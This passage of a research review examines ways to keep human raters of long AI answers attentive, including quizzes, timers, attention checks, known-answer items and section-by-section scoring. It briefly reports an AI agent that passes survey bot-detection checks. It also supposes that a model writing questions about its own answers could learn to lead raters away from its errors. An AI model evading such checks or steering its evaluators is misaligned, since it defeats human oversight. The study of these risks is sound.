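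Faster playback has no good equivalent for raters, who already set their own pace and would have to skim to read 1.5 times as fast. The finding that quizzes helped paid online participants is more useful to an employer. But the groups without quizzes had no other activity in their place, so some of the gain may come from spending longer on the earlier segments. Risko and colleagues did not measure mind wandering, though people who took quizzes reported putting in more effort.

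Quizzes also made people less overconfident. In the second experiment, those who watched at normal speed without quizzes expected to score 59% on the final test and scored about 44%. Those with quizzes expected 53% and scored about 55%. After the test, the two groups judged their performance with similar accuracy, so being tested probably corrects the overconfidence.

These results come from the more cooperative participants. Risko and colleagues excluded 84 of the 717 people who finished, mostly because they admitted to breaking the rules or failed an attention check. At least 17 said they had googled answers, even though everyone earned a flat £5.25. Others may have done the same without admitting it.

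### Two experiments on Prolific that found no benefit

*Testing the testing effect on prolific*, by Kevin Sigayret and colleagues, is less encouraging. In the first of its two experiments, 67 students read texts of about 500 words on ancient Rome and expressionist art. After one text, they answered ten questions about its key terms and saw the correct answers. After the other, they read a list of the key terms with definitions. On the final test, students who had practised with questions on expressionism averaged 8.9 correct answers out of 20, compared with 8.7 for those who had read the list. For ancient Rome, the averages were 10.5 and 10.8.

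The second experiment used a video of about two and a half minutes on how lightning forms. After watching it, some participants wrote down everything they could remember, and the rest watched it again. All then studied a list of the video's 19 key ideas. Among the 129 people who finished, those who had practised recall remembered 7.4 of the ideas two days later and the others 6.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

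Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the two groups in the second experiment were about the same size, the effect size (d) was roughly 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. An experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about 40% of the time. The benefit of around 0.5 that earlier meta-analyses found is at the edge of the interval.

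Many people also dropped out. In the first experiment, 49 of the 120 eligible students did not return for the final test. This couldn't favour either method, since each student used both, but it left few people to compare. In the second, 426 people started and 129 finished. Most of the others left or were ineligible before the researchers divided people into groups, but later dropouts could have made the groups less alike.

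The delay in the first experiment, which was ten weeks according to the paper's text but one week according to a diagram, may also have mattered. After ten weeks, one round of practice on ten definitions may make little difference. The second experiment's two-day delay is much less of a problem, but by then everyone had also studied the full list of ideas, which could have hidden a benefit from recall.

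Sigayret and colleagues suspect that people on Prolific didn't engage deeply enough with the material. The students finished the first session in 14 minutes on average, when the researchers had expected 25. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people by asking them to spend at least three minutes summarising a short text, and 186 of the 426, or 44%, did not. (The paper gives the failure rate as 56%, but that is the share who passed.)

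Low effort can't be the whole explanation, because Risko and colleagues and Assadipour and colleagues found that quizzes helped people from the same platform. Those experiments tested whether quizzes improved learning of the next part of a lecture, within minutes, while Sigayret and colleagues tested memory for already practised material days or weeks later. Raters score an answer soon after reading it, so the favourable experiments are more relevant to them. But if 44% of paid participants ignore a simple instruction about time, an employer can't assume that raters will follow instructions to read slowly and carefully.

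### Timers and text that fades in

A rating interface could enforce a minimum reading time. *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014) tested three ways of doing this with members of an online survey panel in Mexico. The first blocked the "Next" button until people had time to read the page at about 250 words per minute. The second showed the question, then the answer options, then the button. The third made the text fade in one character at a time. The table compares these with the ordinary survey. Between 200 and 250 people finished each version.

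| Version of the survey | Median time | Gave one answer throughout a grid | Quit before the end | Complained about speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 minutes | 10% | 35% | 8% |
| Blocked button | 33 minutes | 8% | 40% | 29% |
| Parts shown in turn | 33 minutes | 6% | 30% | 32% |
| Text fading in | 34 minutes | 3% | 31% | 41% |

Giving the same answer to every item in a grid of questions, a common sign of low effort, was rarest when the text faded in. People contradicted themselves least when the parts appeared one after another. The differences in how many people quit could have been due to chance. However, Revilla and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Kapelner and Chandler on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which text that faded in improved answers more than a timer did but also made more people quit.

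All three versions added about ten minutes. This is surprising, because the minimum times totaled only about 14 minutes for the whole survey, well below what most people took anyway. Perhaps some people looked at something else while they waited and were slow to come back.

Fading text may also be hard to follow. Other participants could choose its speed, and most found 250 words per minute too fast. They then read a short passage at their chosen speed and answered a question about how many bird species it mentioned. Only 63% answered correctly, and another 18% said they hadn't been able to read the text properly. Nobody read the passage without fading, so the fading may not have caused these difficulties.

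Showing text in stages can mislead people about when they have finished. One grid in the survey asked people to choose five options in each column and contained a hidden instruction further down. In the two versions that revealed the survey gradually, the next column appeared as soon as someone chose a single option. In those versions, 3% to 8% of people followed the hidden instruction, compared with 24% to 30% in the ordinary survey. Raters may likewise assume they have read enough if an interface shows the next paragraph as soon as they click something.

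At 250 words per minute, a 1,000-word AI answer would take four minutes to fade in. Raters couldn't skim it on the first pass, but they could still think about something else while the words appeared. The survey results don't show whether the fade-in would help them understand more of the answer or notice more errors.

### Warnings to people who answer too fast

A warning affects fewer people than a timer because only those who hurry see it. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested warnings in six experiments, most of them with more than 2,000 people. Anyone who answered a question in less than 350 milliseconds per word was told that they seemed to have responded very quickly and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. Among people who rushed at least once, the warnings reduced the number of later rushed answers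 by 10% to 24%. A single warning worked about as well as one after every rushed answer, and very few people quit the survey.

Warnings did not make answers more accurate overall. In one experiment, people answered seven simple questions about arithmetic and probability, and 22.6% got at least six right with warnings, compared with 22.0% without. People with some college education but no bachelor's degree did better with warnings (22% compared with 16%), while those with either more or less education did slightly worse. Conrad and colleagues think warnings help when questions are neither too easy nor too hard for someone. But a difference of that size in one of three subgroups could easily be due to chance.

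The same experiment asked half the participants at the start to promise to read each question carefully, and 99% agreed. This half rushed an average of 2.0 of the seven questions, compared with 2.4 for the others. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 39% of those asked to promise got six or seven answers correct, compared with 27% of those who weren't asked, but there was no clear benefit for anyone else. A promise takes only a few seconds, so it would be easy to try with raters, though its effect might wear off if they had to make it every day.

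An employer would need a different threshold for long answers. At 350 milliseconds per word, a rater would get a warning for finishing 1,000 words in less than 5 minutes and 50 seconds, and many people normally read faster than that. Speed warnings would also miss raters whose minds wander while they read slowly.

### Attention checks

Survey researchers often use attention checks to find people who aren't reading. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, used a typical one. It appeared to ask which sports people played, but the instructions told them to choose "other" and type that they had read the instructions. About 93% of their Mechanical Turk workers passed.

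That high rate may partly reflect practice. Hauser and Schwarz (2016), in *Attentive Turkers*, found that Mechanical Turk workers did better on such checks than students. They had predicted this, reasoning that these workers learn from experience. A worker who has seen dozens of checks may know to scan the instructions for one without reading anything else carefully. Raters who do the same job for months would have even more chances to learn what the checks look like.

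Checks can also change how people answer later questions. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, gave people a check either before or after problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. People who did the check first solved more of these problems, and in a second study, doing the check first also improved reasoning about probabilities.

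The benefit doesn't seem to extend to ordinary survey questions. Hauser and colleagues looked at twelve known ways that survey design sways people's answers. For example, 49% of people said the government should be responsible for providing adequate housing when that option came first, but 36% did when it came last. Putting an attention check before the questions did not reduce this effect, and it made a possible difference to only one of the twelve.

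So a check seems to make people look for tricks where they suspect one, without making them more careful in general. This might still help raters, because a false claim in a fluent answer is a little like a trick question. If so, known-answer items could help raters read better when they know that some answers contain planted errors. But neither set of experiments used long texts, and an ordinary AI answer may not look suspicious enough to make a rater check for errors.

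### AI-written answers

People can answer online survey questions without reading them (Rettig and Blom, 2024). Until recently, a well-designed check would usually have caught them. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. In 6,000 trials, the agent passed nearly all of the checks, including logic puzzles, tests of whether it followed instructions, and questions designed to catch machines.

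It is less clear how often this happens in real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who gets help from AI, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that maintains its own account on a platform such as Prolific. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent with its own account would also have to get past checks on its identity, device and long-term behaviour. One of the critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in defending such platforms, but the distinction is reasonable.

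For an employer, the first case is probably the most important. A rater who copies an AI answer and a question about it into a chatbot is a real person with a genuine account and a normal work history, so identity checks won't catch them. Rothschild and colleagues accept that AI help is a legitimate concern, but say researchers have tested ways to detect and reduce it. Asking for written answers doesn't avoid the problem, because a rater could just as easily have a chatbot write a summary. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied how research participants use language models to answer open-ended questions.

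An invented example shows how much this weakens a check. Suppose 80% of raters read an answer properly, and 90% of those get a four-option question about it right. The other 20% guess, and a quarter of them are right. Among the raters with correct answers, the share who read the text is:

(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.72 / 0.77 ≈ 94%

Now suppose the raters who didn't read use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time:

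(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 79%

The employer already knew that 80% of raters had read the text, so a correct answer now tells it almost nothing.

A question can still help raters who answer it themselves, by showing them what they missed. Using it to decide whom to dismiss is riskier. About 35% of the raters who answer wrongly have read the text if the non-readers guess, but this share rises to about 89% if the non-readers use the chatbot. In that case, an employer that dismissed people for wrong answers would mostly dismiss those who had read the text.

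## Building the remedies into a rating interface

Any remedy has to fit into a job that already has a time limit, a rate of pay and quality checks. A two-minute quiz would hardly matter to an expert who has an hour for each comparison, but it would take more than a tenth of a fifteen-minute task.

### How people rate long answers now

casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints a Guardian report on people who rate Google's AI answers for a contractor, GlobalLogic. One rater said that her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. GlobalLogic's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that full-time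 "super raters", who included writers and teachers, at first earned $28 to $32, but that later recruits got $18 to $22. Google told the Guardian that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models. Time pressure and unclear measures of performance also feature in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers.

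Experts who rate for research projects usually get more time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five experts to rank AI-written reports answering scientific questions. *ReportLogic* (2026) had 25 people compare the logic of similar reports. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals ranked pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. In one of the shorter tasks, raters for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) judged 60 pairs of stories on six qualities.

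| Ratings | What the rater reads | Time per task | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through GlobalLogic | About 500 words per response, plus fact-checking | 15 minutes | $16–21 an hour |
| Story pairs | Two stories of about 500 words | 2 to 7 minutes, depending on the rater | – |
| Hwang and colleagues | Three research reports | 45 to 50 minutes | $31 an hour |
| *ReportLogic* | Two research reports | – | $28 per comparison |
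| *GDPval* | Two or more pieces of professional work | Over an hour | – |

Rating work can take a substantial fraction of the time needed to do it. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), experts in GDPval needed 109 minutes to review work that took an expert 404 minutes to do.

Employers and researchers check ratings in several ways. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three people with PhD-level expertise score each research report from 1 to 10, then averaged their scores. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large dataset of preferences between AI responses. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, raters later had to give written reasons for 28% of their choices, and the researchers removed more than 350 people. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) flagged anyone who selected and copied the text, in case they were pasting it into a chatbot. *When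 Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid by the hour and limited raters to six hours a day to reduce fatigue. Its raters spent 30 to 40 minutes on each pair of scientific peer reviews, looking for contradictions between them.

Some checks could work against careful readers. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people compared each pair of responses and gave their reasons in 10 to 50 words. The researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed most. If only one of five raters reads far enough to find a contradiction in the ninth paragraph, that rater's judgement is the most likely to be discarded.

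### How much raters read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, provide the most direct evidence. They blurred the text on the screen so that people had to move the cursor over it to read. They paid 300 people on Prolific $3 each to complete a tutorial and then choose the more helpful of two AI responses ten times. The prompt and the two responses came to 356 words on average.

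People's cursors rested long enough to count as reading on only 55% of the words in the responses. People may have read some of the other 45% too, since readers can take in short words without stopping on them. But the skipped words clustered near the ends of the responses, especially the rejected ones, which suggests that people often decided partway through.

Raters who disagreed had covered 57% of the words, almost the same share as raters who agreed (58%). The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the ratings. However, two raters who both stop halfway can agree and still miss the same error in the second half. The responses also averaged fewer than 150 words, and a long report gives raters far more to skip.

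Two other studies recorded only time. The fastest rater of the story pairs took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which is more than 550 words per minute even if scoring took no time. The researchers kept this person's ratings because the pace was steady and the scores did not distort the results. In *Howzat?* (2024), people chose between hints for beginner programmers and sped up from about 40 seconds per choice to about 20. The researchers concluded that they probably weren't reading most of the hints in full, though some hints appeared more than once.

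None of these studies measured mind wandering or tested a remedy for it. Some of the evidence for scoring in parts, marking passages and known-answer items comes from people paid to judge or label text. The evidence for inserted questions comes from students and other volunteers, and the evidence for reading aloud comes from readers and proofreaders, so the effects of these two on raters can only be inferred.

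### A question after each section

Suppose a rater is scoring a 6,000-word research report in twelve sections, and the interface asks a short question after each. The rater has less reason to skip the end of a section, and a rater who can't answer the question can still go back and reread. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking about the later parts of responses, where their raters skipped most, but they didn't test this.

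The experiments on students suggest that the benefits would be modest. Questions after a passage helped readers remember what the questions covered, but factual questions helped with the rest of the text only when readers spent longer on it. Students in Rivers and colleagues' experiment took about 15 seconds to type an answer to a prequestion. At that speed, twelve questions would add three minutes, or $1 at $20 an hour, not counting any rereading.

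Raters can answer such questions by searching the text for a keyword or asking a chatbot. A question that draws on two distant paragraphs is harder to answer by searching, though no harder for a chatbot.

### Quizzes compared with rereading

An employer that can afford a few more minutes per answer could also spend them on a second reading. At 240 words per minute, a 6,000-word report takes 25 minutes. Suppose quizzes reduce mind wandering from 47% of the time to 40%, as in the lecture experiment by Welhaf and colleagues. The rater then reads this many more words attentively:

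6,000 × (0.47 − 0.40) = 420

Without quizzes, the rater misses 47% of the words on the first reading. If lapses on the second reading are independent of those on the first, the rater is attentive for 53% of the missed words the second time. Each minute of rereading therefore recovers:

240 × 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 60 words

Seven minutes of rereading would recover the same 420 words. Quizzes that take longer than that in total would do worse than rereading.

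These rates come from a lecture, and from a comparison with restudy instead of uninterrupted watching. The break-even point also depends on how people reread:

| Assumption | Missed words recovered per minute | Break-even time for quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 7.0 minutes |
| Mind wandering falls from 30% to 23% | 50 | 8.3 minutes |
| Attentive for only 40% of missed words the second time | 45 | 9.3 minutes |
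| Rereads only the missed passages | 127 | 3.3 minutes |

The second row uses a typical rate for reading. The third allows for people losing attention at the same dull passages twice, or being bored by a text they have already seen. The last row is the best case for rereading, which few raters could achieve because people often don't know which passages they missed.

If quizzes were as frequent and as long as in the lecture experiment, a 25-minute text would need about five minutes of quizzes, which would be slightly better than ordinary rereading. Twelve 15-second questions would take three minutes and seem better still, but nobody has shown that such short questions hold attention as well as two-minute quizzes. If they had half the effect, they would gain 210 words and break even at three and a half minutes.

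The calculation treats all words as equally important and leaves out what readers learn from the questions. It also assumes that raters reread when told to. A wrong answer might be the best prompt for rereading, since it shows the rater where to look.

### Questions shown in advance

A rater who sees questions before reading an answer knows what to look for. Such questions suit requirements that the employer can identify from the user's request. If someone asked for safe doses for a child and an adult, the interface could show the question, "Does the answer give both doses?" The employer can write that question without reading the answer. It can also help the rater notice an omission, which questions based on the answer's content cannot do.

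Prompts take little time. Rivers and colleagues' students spent about eight seconds on each plain statement of what to look for, and these statements worked about as well as questions. But such prompts may also narrow attention to what they cover. If a prompt mentions two doses, for example, a rater can deliberately find them, tick the box and skip the rest.

An employer could require raters to read both research reports in full before comparing them on each quality, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does. Showing the detailed checklist only after that reading would reduce the narrowing of attention, but the items would no longer be prequestions, and raters would need time to look things up.

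### Who writes the questions

A textbook's questions can serve thousands of students, but an AI answer may have only three raters. Writing questions about that answer requires reading it first, which takes about as much work as another rating.

The easiest solution is to use questions that fit any text. After each section, the interface could pick a paragraph at random and ask the rater to state its main claim in a sentence. Raters can't predict which paragraph will come up, and nobody has to prepare an answer if the purpose is to make the rater think back. But checking the replies would take extra work, and if nobody checks them, some raters will type anything.

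Language models can write specific questions quickly, and researchers already use them for similar jobs. *UniSumEval* (2024) had several models draft key facts, and people then checked that each was correct, important and relevant to the source text. For *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), three postgraduates earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses, for checking material that included machine-written questions. Hwang and colleagues describe using a model to automatically draft and merge lists of points that a good report should cover. Another model then uses the list to grade reports, but a human rater could use one too.

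These safeguards matter most if a model writes questions about its own text. The medicine answer, for example, first warns against aspirin and later recommends it. A model that failed to detect the contradiction could generate the question "Which painkiller can patients take with this medicine?" and store "aspirin" as the correct reply. The interface would then mark a rater wrong for objecting, and other raters might conclude that the dangerous advice is right.

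The model is also unlikely to ask about something it left out or a source it misread. Its questions would direct raters to the points it treats as important, and the wording might make those points more convincing. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. A question that takes a claim for granted might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test questions. If a company rewarded the model for the scores raters gave after answering its questions, training could favour questions that lead raters away from its mistakes.

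Using a different model removes some of these problems, but two models can share the same false belief. It would be safer to give the second model the user's request and reliable sources, but not the answer. The questions would then be about what a good answer should contain, and a person could check a sample of them.

### A score for each section

If raters have to score each section before they see the next, they can't form an opinion halfway through and stop reading. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested a much finer version of this idea on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. In one method, three people each scored a whole summary for how faithful it was to its source. In the other, three people judged whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses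 that were supported.

The table shows how much raters differed in their scores for the same summary, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause-by-clause scores were more consistent in every case, and both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. But consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because three raters who marked every clause as supported without reading it would agree perfectly. The overall scores for the stories also came from an earlier study with its own raters, so the large difference there may be partly due to who did the rating.

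Scoring every clause would be far too slow for long answers. Without highlighting, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause. If a clause is about ten words long, a 1,000-word answer would take nearly 70 minutes and a 6,000-word report about seven hours. At the $15 to $20 an hour that Krishna and colleagues paid, scoring the report would cost more than $100. Raters presumably spent much of that time checking a source document of several thousand words, so scoring would be faster if they only had to judge whether an answer made sense.

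Scoring a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries similarly to scoring all of them, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89, though raters' scores varied 30% to 40% more. Sampling half the clauses works for finding out which system makes more errors, but it will miss any one dangerous sentence half the time.

Scoring twelve 500-word sections would take much less time, but LongEval didn't test sections that long. The extra time would depend on how much raters had to do for each score. In a second task set by Hwang and colleagues, experts flagged irrelevant passages, judged whether each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight of its central claims. That presumably takes much longer than ranking three reports, which already cost about $25 per comparison.

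Averages can also hide serious errors. If one clause in a hundred recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, the answer still scores 99%. And a rater who scores each paragraph separately can miss a contradiction between two of them. The interface would therefore need a way to report serious errors and, at the end, a question about the whole answer.

The easiest way to cheat is to give every section the same score. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 in the later batches, and the rise was clear for two of the three. Agreement between them also fell most steeply in those later batches. An employer could watch for such runs, but a good answer may deserve the same high score in every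 section.

### Marking the passage that supports a score

The interface could ask raters to highlight the sentences behind their score. They would have to return to the text, and a second person could check a marked error without reading the whole answer. Highlighting works better for low scores than for high ones, because a rater can mark an error such as a wrong dose, but no single passage shows that an answer is free of errors. If only low scores required a highlight, though, a lazy rater could avoid the work by giving every answer a high score.

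Little evidence suggests that marking passages improves judgements. In *ER-Test* (2022), crowdworkers labelled short items, and some also marked the words that supported their label. Agreement on the labels was 0.70 with marking and 0.74 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers paid 35 cents per item with marking and 25 cents without, based on rough estimates of the time needed.

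Marking all the relevant evidence in a document takes much longer than reading it. Workers for *ERASER* (2019) spent an average of 21 minutes marking all the evidence for an answer in documents of 800 to 1,500 tokens (roughly 600 to 1,100 words), which take less than five minutes to read. The job took longer than expected, so the $1.50 paid per document came to only about $4.30 an hour. An employer would do better to ask for one or two passages, although raters could then pick the first sentence that looked relevant.

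Ready-made highlights are another remedy, but they may save little time. Krishna and colleagues altered some summary clauses to make them false and highlighted the source sentences that raters might need. Raters judged 92% of the clauses correctly with highlights and 93% without. The highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary, before raters had got to know the source. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that good highlights could speed up crowdworkers' decisions, but that a mixture of good and bad ones slowed them down more than consistently bad ones. Bad highlights from a model might also draw raters' attention away from the model's errors.

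### Pay tied to known-answer items

Known-answer items give raters a reason to read every answer carefully, provided they can't tell which items those are. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people on Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two AI responses for nine items, two of which had known answers. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The two items looked like the rest for half the participants, while the other half saw versions containing an explicit instruction, such as to select Response 2.

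With the disguised items, people who earned the bonus got 92.2% of the other seven choices right, and those who missed it got 81.1%. With the explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised items separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but with only 45 people per version, the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The proofreading experiments by Ho, Suri and colleagues provide better evidence on that question.

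The disguised items were also easy. The researchers picked pairs for which a model gave the right choice a probability above 99.99%, and in several of the published pairs one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. A rater can often decide such a pair after one sentence. To test whether people read a long answer to the end, an employer would have to put the deciding flaw near the end.

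Two items are too few to base pay on. The table shows who would earn a bonus under three rules, assuming each item has two options, a careful rater gets 95% right, and a careless one guesses at random.

| Rule for the bonus | Careful rater | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 90% | 25% |
| 10 out of 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| At least 8 out of 10 | 99% | 5% |

Requiring raters to answer every known-answer item correctly excludes many good raters once there are more than a few items. *Beyond Labels* (2026) excluded anyone who missed one. Together with other checks, this left 83 of 101 people on one task and 63 on another.

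But ten items take more than four hours to read when each is a 6,000-word report. An employer could reduce that time by planting tests within single sections. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who scores 100 sections would get ten. It also warns that workers flag items they recognise when employers reuse a small pool. They can then save their effort for the items that pay.

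Even raters who can't recognise the items have a reason to put in less effort. In the mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, a rater who is comfortably above the pass mark can do less work and still be almost sure of the bonus. More items make the score more precise, so the rater can aim closer to the pass mark. The model predicts that when there are already many items, quadrupling the number would cut the company's loss from not being able to observe raters' effort to about a quarter if pay rose in proportion to the score. Under a pass mark, the loss would fall only to somewhat less than half.

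Many comparisons have no certain answer, because careful people prefer different responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that even an ideal expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater to judge that rater's care on three of four datasets. They propose showing raters some of the same items twice. If a rater is careful with a share η of items and otherwise guesses, and careful judgements still vary by an amount δ, the two answers match with probability:

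½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time would match on about 93% of repeats, and one who is careful 80% of the time would match on about 86%. Telling them apart reliably would still take more than a hundred repeats. Raters might also remember their first answer. A rater who always chose the longer response would be perfectly consistent without reading either one.

### Planted errors with feedback

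An employer can also use known-answer items to teach. It could change one fact in a good answer, wait for the rater to submit a score, and then show the error if the rater missed it. The rater would learn about the lapse while the text was still on screen and could reread it. Over time, raters might become less confident that they had taken in everything they scrolled past.

No experiment has tested this on people who rate long AI answers. The interface should give the feedback after an answer, not partway through, because feedback in Robison's experiment made people think about their performance. It could plant errors the way *LongEval* did for its highlighting test, which changed names or added negations in 50 clauses and adjusted the surrounding text to keep the summary consistent. Raters did well, but they judged one clause at a time, and half of the clauses were wrong.

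If one answer in ten contains a planted error, about a tenth of the raters' time produces no usable scores. Someone also has to prepare the errors and keep the altered answers out of the training data. Raters may learn to look only for altered names and numbers, or stop reading once they have found one error. They may also mark more correct sentences as wrong without getting better at distinguishing them from errors. The employer should vary the errors and count false alarms.

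### Reading aloud

Reading aloud needs no questions, answer keys or planted errors, and it makes skimming hard. But the only promising evidence that it helps people catch mistakes comes from Cushing and Bodner's proofreading experiment, which was about grammar and word choice. The two laboratories that measured mind wandering got opposite results.

Reading aloud would also be slow. At 150 words per minute, a 6,000-word report takes 40 minutes, 15 more than reading it silently at 240. By the earlier calculation, silently rereading for those 15 minutes would recover about 900 missed words. To match that, reading aloud would have to cut mind wandering by 15 percentage points, slightly more than it did in the laboratory with the more favourable result.

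Raters could play a synthetic voice into the microphone, or read every word while thinking about something else. Listeners were barely able to tell from recordings when readers' minds had wandered. An employer might still ask raters to read aloud a few sentences in which one wrong word could do harm, such as those giving a dose or a final recommendation. That would take less than a minute per answer.
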